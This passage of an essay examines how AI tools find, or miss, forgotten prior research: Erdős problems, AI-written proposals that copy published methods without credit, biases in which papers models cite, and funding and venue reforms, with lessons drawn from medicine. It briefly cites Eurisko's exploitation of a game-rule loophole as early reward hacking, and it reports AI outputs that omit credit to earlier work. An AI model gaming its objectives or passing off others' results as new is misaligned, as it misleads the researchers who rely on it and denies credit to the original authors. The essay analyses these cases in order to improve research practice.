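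Such losses waste people's time. As a graduate student, Sawhney worked for a while on problem 490, which somebody had already solved in 1976 in a paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős".

Scientific American later reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column since October, mostly by searching the literature. In January 2026, models began to write proofs of their own, and it again became unclear which results were new. GPT-5.2 Pro proved problem 397, which turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the mathematical olympiad, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Proof checkers can verify that a proof is correct but not that it is new. When an AI solved problem 728 more or less by itself that month, Tao, a mathematician who keeps a public record of such results, noted that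 in most previous cases somebody had later found a solution in the literature.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports about 25 cases in which an AI solved a problem with little human help and people found comparable earlier work only afterwards. Each case is either an independent rediscovery or an unacknowledged copy, and it is usually impossible to tell which. Epoch AI points out that a solution in the literature may also have been in the model's training data.

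### How much the searches miss

*Recall* is the share of relevant papers that a search finds. Measuring it requires a complete list of the relevant papers, and nobody has such a list for forgotten work. Adamidi and colleagues found 14 peer-reviewed studies of search and recommendation systems built on language models. Three tested their systems on established benchmarks and reported recall, while four did not evaluate the search at all. Several others asked experts to rate the papers found, which does not show how many relevant papers the search missed.

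The Erdős problems allow a rough estimate of the recall of GPT-5's sweep. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Google's Gemini on 700 problems still marked open. They resolved 13, of which five had solutions that seemed to be new and eight had solutions already in the literature. If those eight were on Bloom's list in October 2025, GPT-5 missed them and found ten others, so its recall was at most 10 out of 18, or 56%.

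The best controlled figures come from *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025). Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o rewrite each of 480 research papers, on 12 topics, as a new proposal worded to hide its source. They then tested whether two language models could detect the copying.

| What the model could use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The source paper itself | 88.8% | 89.0% |
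| Searches of Semantic Scholar | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Only what it remembered | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Both models were good at recognising a match once they had the right paper, so most failures came from not finding it. Dividing the second row by the first suggests the searches found the source about 58% of the time for Claude and 77% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's better memory may simply reflect that it wrote the disguised versions. OpenScholar, a search system with 45 million papers, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 proposals that Gupta and Pruthi gave them.

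The test was easy in one respect, because the 480 papers came from Semantic Scholar searches and so were certain to be in the database. But both models date from 2024 and could make only five rounds of queries. Today's agents search much more persistently and probably do better, but these figures can't show by how much.

A failed search is also stronger evidence that a problem is open when the search has higher recall. Bloom, Tao and others now post the searches in which a model found no earlier solution, as a "soft certificate" that the problem is open. Suppose that 20% of the problems on a list have a forgotten solution and a search finds 60% of those. After a failed search, the chance that a solution exists is still 0.08 / 0.88, or about 9%. A failed search by a second model lowers this figure further only if that model can find some of the papers the first one missed.

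### Published ideas in AI-written research

Gupta and Pruthi also checked 50 research documents that language models had written without being told to copy. Thirty-six were proposals they generated with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a published system that reads related papers, drafts hundreds of ideas and keeps the best. Four came from the study that introduced this system, and ten were sample papers by another system, The AI Scientist.

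Gupta and Pruthi asked thirteen experts in language processing to assume that documents on their own subject were plagiarised and to look for earlier versions of the ideas. The experts scored each document from 1, for completely original, to 5, for a method that matches one or two earlier papers step by step. A score of 4 meant that much of the method combined two or three earlier works. For every 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the researchers who wrote the earlier papers and adjusted the score if those researchers disagreed with it.

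These authors confirmed a score of 5 for 14% of the documents and a score of 4 for another 10%, or 24% in all. The total is 36% if it includes cases where no author could be reached. None of the documents credited the source. The system's plagiarism filter, which searches Semantic Scholar and discards only about 1% of proposals, had passed every proposal that scored 5.

One of the copies shows how renaming can happen automatically. The proposal, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", matched a 2023 paper on measuring how sure a language model is of its answers, but the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" had become a "resonance graph". Experts in the earlier study had read the proposal without noticing the match, probably because they were asked to judge its novelty and feasibility, not to look for a source.

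With only 50 documents, the true rate could plausibly be from about 14% to 37%. Experts who expect plagiarism may also overestimate it, and the original authors did lower four scores by two points or more. More seriously, the study did not have experts assess human-written proposals under the same instructions. It therefore shows that AI-written proposals often repeat published methods, but not that they do so more often than human ones.

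Something similar can happen to experts working with a model. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several wrong arguments, it produced an elegant proof of half the answer, and they found the other half themselves. They then learned that Noga Alon had posted the full result almost three years earlier. GPT-5's proof was exactly the same as his. When someone asked GPT-5 Pro afresh what it knew about the question, it found Alon's paper, which the request for a proof had not brought up. Feng and colleagues call this danger "subconscious plagiarism".

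The mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026 provides rarer evidence. Its 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups, include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in complexity theory, so these systems plainly do much more than retrieve old answers. For ten of the groups, OpenAI also published summaries of the AI's reasoning. *What the Machine Invented* examined 38 groups and used nine of the summaries. Two of the nine name earlier work that the corresponding paper leaves out. One is for the paper on charged gases, which never cites Cheverry and Ibrahim. The other is for a paper that proves a formula about spin glasses, which are disordered magnets, and extends ideas by Mourrat and Panchenko and by Barbier and Panchenko without naming them.

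Both papers omit credit for earlier work, but the analysis found no precedent for some steps in each, so the omissions concern parts of the proofs and not the main results.

The analysis lists an uncited forerunner for ten of the 38 groups. Most of these have no summary that would show whether the system knew of the earlier work. The record-breaking bound on the speed of matrix multiplication, for example, follows a template from a 2026 paper by Alman and Li that it doesn't cite. The list needs checking, because an AI model made the comparisons with the literature and nobody has independently validated them. At least one of the ten is wrong. According to another part of the analysis, that paper acknowledges its forerunner, a preprint Tanaka posted two days before the date on OpenAI's manuscript.

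### Which papers language models cite

When a model suggests references from memory, it strongly favours well-known ones. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four fields and checked about 70,000 answers against three databases. Between 11% and 57% of each model's references failed the check, though some of these were real papers with garbled details, so the rate of invention is lower. Among the references that passed, the typical paper had 359 to 1,133 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for the typical paper in these fields. Between 77% and 92% were free to read online, compared with 50% to 55% of the literature as a whole.

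The citation counts partly reflect the prompts, which asked for "influential" or "seminal" papers. The models' preference for open-access work is harder to explain by the wording of the prompts. The models also did worst in structural engineering, where most research appears in subscription journals, and best in AI, where most of it is online.

Naser suggests keeping only references that several models generate independently. Of the references that at least three models generated, 96% were real, compared with 17% of those that only one model generated. This is a good way to remove fabrications, but it would also remove a real but obscure paper that only one model cited.

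The evidence on whether language models favour newer or older papers looks contradictory. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) reports that Andres Algaba and colleagues found in 2025 that models favour more recent papers. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed citations from 1,746 papers presented at language-processing conferences in 2025, had six models fill the gaps, and found that the models cited older papers than people do.

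Much of the conflict between the two findings probably comes from what the models' choices were compared with. The people in Liu's sample cited very new work, on average only two to three years old. All the papers appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have learned of the newest work that people cited. That explains only part of the pattern, which persisted among cited works published before any model's training data ended. Even where the gap was widest, in citations that contrast a paper with earlier work, the models' choices were only about four to five and a half years old. Those choices would look recent next to the references in a mathematics paper, which are often well over ten years old. Neither finding suggests that models will bring up research from the 1970s without being directed to it.

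Liu's group found that people cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7–10% of cases, while the models did so in less than 2%. This difference could help against neglect, because a model has no colleagues to favour and its suggestions may reach beyond the writers a researcher usually reads. The papers it suggests from outside that group are still likely to be famous ones.

### What the tools can and cannot surface

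An agent that searches for a particular result can find it even in a paper with few citations. For decades, people had overlooked the remark that solved problem 1043. Little-cited papers are at a disadvantage mainly when a model answers from memory or a search tool ranks results by citations.

Different vocabulary is also less of an obstacle than it used to be, at least in mathematics, where results have exact statements and a model can check whether one implies another. The formula for comparing representations and the conflict between fairness criteria are results of this kind. Superposition and entanglement are much looser ideas, so a search can return them together but can't settle whether they are the same.

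An agent can't retrieve papers that are not online or not in the database it uses. A tool that searches only PubMed won't find a report on college admissions tests, whatever the search terms. If the full text is behind a paywall, an agent may see only the abstract, which would not include a side remark like the one in the 1961 paper.

Known cases from machine learning safety may not test these tools fairly. If an agent were given the 2014 paper on adversarial images and brought up the work on spam filters, it might only be repeating a later history by Biggio and Roli, which connects the two and which a current model has probably trained on. A fair test would need a connection that nobody has yet written down, and specialists would have to judge whether the agent was right.

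## What researchers, venues and funders can do

A search agent can help recover a forgotten paper only if somebody runs the search and acts on the result. Researchers can do this themselves, conferences and journals can ask for it before publication, and funders can insist on it or pay for it. Machine learning has very little evidence about which of these measures work. Medicine has more, because a needless clinical trial can harm patients as well as waste money, and researchers there have counted citations to earlier evidence since the 1990s.

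### The evidence from medicine

The best-known example is aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding during surgery. In 2005 Dean Fergusson and colleagues put 64 trials of it in date order and recalculated the combined result after each one. The effect on bleeding was clear after the twelfth trial, in 1992, but researchers ran dozens more. *Aprotinin*, from Testing Treatments, blames funders, universities, ethics committees and journals as well as the researchers.

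However, *The aprotinin saga and the risks of conducting meta-analyses* (Rosén, 2009) points out that the trials had settled whether aprotinin reduces bleeding but not whether it raises the risk of death. In 2008 a large trial called BART found that patients given aprotinin were about 50% more likely to die than those given other drugs for the same purpose. Canadian and European regulators later criticised BART, and its authors have defended it. Of the 51 smaller trials Rosén examined, only seven were designed to study deaths, and none had enough patients to detect a difference.

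More research was needed after 1992, but most of the trials were the wrong kind. A review of the earlier work would have shown which question was still open. BART supports this, since two people who wrote a review of the earlier trials also helped to plan it.

Robinson and Goodman (2011), in *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research*, measured how common such neglect is. They examined 1,523 trials and found that the median trial cited 21% of the earlier trials of the same treatment that it could have cited. Of the trials with at least five predecessors, 23% cited none of them and another 23% cited only one. The median number of earlier trials cited was two, regardless of how many there were.

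Researchers may have read some of the earlier trials they didn't cite, so the figures don't measure ignorance directly. But the later trials addressed the same questions as the earlier ones, in the same field, so unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain most of the missing citations.

### Researchers

Before committing months to a project, researchers can describe the problem without their own field's terms and ask who else has needed to solve it. For example, "Do these two networks have similar representations?" can be restated as "Do these two tables of distances agree?", a question ecologists and geneticists have also asked. An AI search tool can suggest what other fields call the idea.

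Suppose a search for earlier work takes two working days, and finding the result in an older paper would save 40. Searching then saves time on average if more than one search in 20 finds such a paper. Nobody knows the real rate, but this threshold is low.

The older method also makes a useful baseline. Gehrmann's test of a 2022 translation metric against much larger models needed little computing power, and it showed where the large models were and weren't better. But researchers have little reason to make a rival method work well, and they may tune it badly, which would make the new method look better than it is. Asking somebody who knows the older method to check the settings removes much of this risk.

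A survey that connects two literatures saves other people the search, as Hutchinson and Mitchell's comparison of fairness criteria did for machine learning and educational testing. But surveys take a long time to write and help only if people read them. Kornblith's group, for example, didn't use the warnings in Josse and Holmes's review of the RV coefficient. A survey would probably help most if popular reading lists for newcomers linked to it.

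People can't know an idea is new until they have looked, which weakens the usual objection that so much reading slows newcomers down and discourages good ideas. Somebody who learns that experts tried an idea and gave it up may drop it too soon. McLennan, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues (2021), in *Barriers and Facilitating Factors for Conducting Systematic Evidence Assessments*, heard similar views when they interviewed Swiss clinical researchers. One investigator said that published work would not help in designing an innovative idea.

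Critics of Redwood Research's project on adversarial training for language models thought a more thorough literature review might have led the team to a better approach, but they accepted that such reading can make people dismiss ideas too easily. An adviser to the project defended its ambitious goal. He also said the team had been stuck for a few weeks on what turned out to be a standard problem in the literature, and that it seemed to care more about related work afterwards.

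A reasonable compromise is for researchers to work on a problem for a week or two, then search the literature before committing months to it. They still get a fresh look at the problem, and having struggled with it makes a relevant old paper easier to recognise.

### Conferences and journals

A journal's simplest option is to require authors to cite earlier work, but medicine's experience with such rules is discouraging. In *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2023) looked at 4,003 trials that could have cited at least one *systematic review*, a structured search for all the studies on a question and a summary of their results. The share that cited one rose from 35.5% to 71.8% over the period.

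Journals' rules seem to have had little to do with the increase. Over the whole period, 61.3% of trials in journals that explicitly required such a citation included one, compared with 56.0% in journals with no such rule. Jia and colleagues found no association after adjusting for other differences between the trials. Only 142 of the trials came from journals with an explicit requirement, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Jia and colleagues suspect that journals don't enforce the rule. A machine learning conference that adds a line to its submission checklist should expect little change unless a reviewer can check the answer.

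Ideally, that reviewer would come from the older field. A single reviewer's question about ROUGE exposed a gap in Stiennon's paper on summaries. But organisers have to choose reviewers before anyone knows which field the earlier result is in. A search tool could suggest people who wrote the closest older papers, but they would have to volunteer for another field's conference, and some would insist on citations to their own work. The separate reviewer pools that Jha's group wants might produce better-informed reviews, but would make an outsider less likely to see the paper.

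Joint workshops bring people together before they have written their papers. BlackboxNLP, the computational linguists' workshop, held a panel in 2023, the year the linguists' dispute with mechanistic interpretability researchers became public. By 2025 people from both sides were writing a survey together, but they had other reasons to cooperate, so the panel may have made little difference. The 2007 workshop on adversarial learning showed that a shared venue is not enough.

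Conferences can also publish reflections on earlier papers. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog mention the Retrospectives Workshop at NeurIPS in 2019, where researchers discussed past work, often their own. Researchers who have since discovered an earlier version of their idea could use such a workshop to acknowledge it, much as Elhage's group did by revising its web page, but this works only if they volunteer.

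A track for critiques would let anyone submit a short paper showing that a published result has an older version. The linguists could have used it to publish their 2023 complaints with references and arguments, instead of joking on social media. The main risk is that people with something to gain would submit many priority claims. Reviewers would need to check each claim against the old papers, since even well-founded complaints, such as Biggio and Roli's, can contain errors.

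Test-of-time awards mostly recognise work that is already well known. In 2022 ICML gave its award to a 2012 paper by Battista Biggio and two colleagues on poisoning a model's training data, by then a well-known subject. The award goes to papers that appeared at ICML ten years earlier, so the spam papers of 2004 and 2005 and Cole's work on fair selection could never have won it. A prize for finding forgotten results would do more to draw attention to neglected work.

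### Funders

Funders have more leverage than journals because they can refuse to pay before the work starts. People in medicine have been asking for decades for a rule that new studies must review earlier work. *Redundant trials can be prevented* describes a 1993 proposal that every trial should include a thorough review of earlier trials. Three years later, Julian Savulescu and two colleagues accused ethics committees of acting unethically by approving unnecessary research. Ethics committee members told McLennan's group that judging the earlier evidence was up to the researcher.

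The UK's National Institute for Health Research (NIHR) requires applicants to justify new research by existing evidence. Bhurke, Cook and colleagues (2015), in *Using systematic reviews to inform NIHR HTA trial planning and design*, compared trials that one NIHR programme funded in 2006–2008 with those it funded in 2013, after its application requirements had changed. All 34 of the 2013 trials used a systematic review, compared with 42 of the 47 earlier trials.

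This is only weak evidence that the requirement changed behaviour. If nothing had changed, all five exceptions would still have fallen in the earlier group about 6% of the time. The study had no comparison group, citing reviews was becoming more common everywhere, and several of its authors worked for the funder. The result also depends on what counts as using a review. Jones, Conroy and colleagues (2013), in *The use of systematic reviews in the planning, design and conduct*, had examined almost the same early trials and counted only 37 out of 48 as having used one.

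Still, the NIHR's rates are far above the average. *Justification of research using systematic reviews continues to be inconsistent* (Andreasen, Nørgaard and colleagues, 2022) combined 19 studies of clinical research and found that researchers used a systematic review to justify 42% of new studies. Jia's group also found that 44.8% of industry-funded trials cited a review, against 64.0% of trials with other funding. This fits the idea that funders influence whether researchers cite reviews, although industry-funded trials differ in other ways too.

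The reviews had a limited effect on how researchers designed the trials. Of the 34 applications from 2013, 32 used a review to justify comparing the treatments, but only five used one to choose or define an outcome, and only one to choose a dose or how often to give it. Researchers can easily meet a requirement to cite earlier work without learning much from it.

A review also takes time and money that researchers rarely have before a grant arrives. McLennan and colleagues' interviewees estimated that only 10–30% of Swiss trials begin with a systematic review. They described clinicians preparing applications at weekends and having to pay for reviews themselves. Funders could address this with a small planning grant that pays for the review before they decide on the main project.

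A funder of AI safety research could ask applicants for a single page listing the fields and terms they searched, the closest earlier result and what their project would add to it. Full systematic reviews would suit machine learning badly, because they are slow and work best when earlier studies address a narrow question in similar words. The funder could pay outside specialists to check a random sample of the pages. Some applicants would treat the page as a formality, but a specialist could often catch them by naming an obvious paper they had missed.

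Bringing in people who already know another literature may work better than asking safety researchers to search it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) already does part of this through the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025. AISI says that progress will need contributions from fields as different as cognitive science and learning theory. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 grants and brought the total funding to £27 million. Applications have closed, and AISI thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

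Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, wrote a guide to 21 research directions for its call for proposals on AI safety. The guide links to hundreds of papers and blog posts but covers recent work, so applicants who rely on it could miss older results. According to Coefficient Giving's *Apply for Funding*, another of its funds pays scholars to write "living literature reviews" and keep them up to date, preferably on topics related to policy. The same arrangement would suit a survey connecting interpretability with neuroscience and statistics.

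### Searching for unintended safety research

Funders could also pay for literature searches that are not tied to a particular project. One proposal is to systematically search ordinary AI research for results that bear on safety even though they weren't meant to. An example is Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which exploited a loophole in the rules of a role-playing game and won the US championship in 1981 and 1982, an early case of what safety researchers later called reward hacking.

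Few people can recognise neglected earlier results, and most of them want to do other work. An open call for suggestions might attract too many bad ones. A language model could flag candidates for specialists to check, though it might miss subtle connections.

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, an essay by a doctoral student, gives some reason to expect a search to produce results. It lists nine lines of academic work that bear on alignment, including inverse reinforcement learning, which infers somebody's goals from their behaviour. The student found these without searching systematically. Some readers replied that research with other aims rarely helps with the core problems of alignment. They may be right, but a search could still be worthwhile because, in the known cases, the older literature mostly provided corrections, controls and warnings, which make tests of safety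 methods more reliable.

A cheap trial would be to search other fields for answers to the open problems in Sharkey's survey of mechanistic interpretability, as mathematicians did for Erdős's problems. The survey's problems are much vaguer, so specialists would have to judge whether an old result answers one. Counting the useful matches would show whether a larger search is worth paying for.

Historical research is a slower way to find such connections. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog found more than 40 works on the history of machine learning. They warn that popular accounts by practitioners give too much space to the writer's own past, and they want the field to support dedicated research that meets historians' standards. Perhaps few engineers will read the results, but a history can also give them something they can use, as Hutchinson and Mitchell's did.

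### Independent checks and a proposed code

Funders can also pay for attempts to replicate or refute published results. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes eight principles for safety research. Under these principles, researchers should release code and data, report negative results, and arrange at least one independent attempt to refute any major safety claim.

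In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten alignment papers for five good practices. Nine discussed the limits of their results, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. Only one person assessed the papers, and the sample was so small that the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs from 0% to 27.8%.

The test is also hard to pass, because other people can rarely replicate a result before the paper announcing it comes out. Counting later papers that repeat the work would be fairer. Navaie also scored eight well-known papers from 0 to 2 on each principle, and writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group, but Navaie's table shows averages of 0.75 to 1 for it in three of the four groups.

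A company that is alone in adopting such a code bears costs that its competitors avoid. Navaie therefore wants conferences to require these practices, and funders to spend 5–10% of their safety research budgets on teams that try to refute prominent claims. For a programme the size of the Alignment Project, that would be £1.35–2.7 million. A lottery would choose some of the claims to check, so that researchers couldn't steer the checkers away from weak results. One advantage of the funding proposal over a citation rule is that it pays somebody to do the checking.

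The case for conference rules is weaker. Navaie cites CONSORT, a reporting guideline for clinical trials, as a precedent. CONSORT recommends citing a systematic review, but Jia's group found that trials did so at almost the same rate in journals that refer to the guideline (56.6%) as in journals with no requirement (56.0%).

Independent checks don't address neglect, since an experiment that replicates can still repeat a result from the 1970s. None of the code's eight principles requires a search for earlier work, although one recommends audits across disciplines, so a researcher could follow the code and still publish an old result as new.
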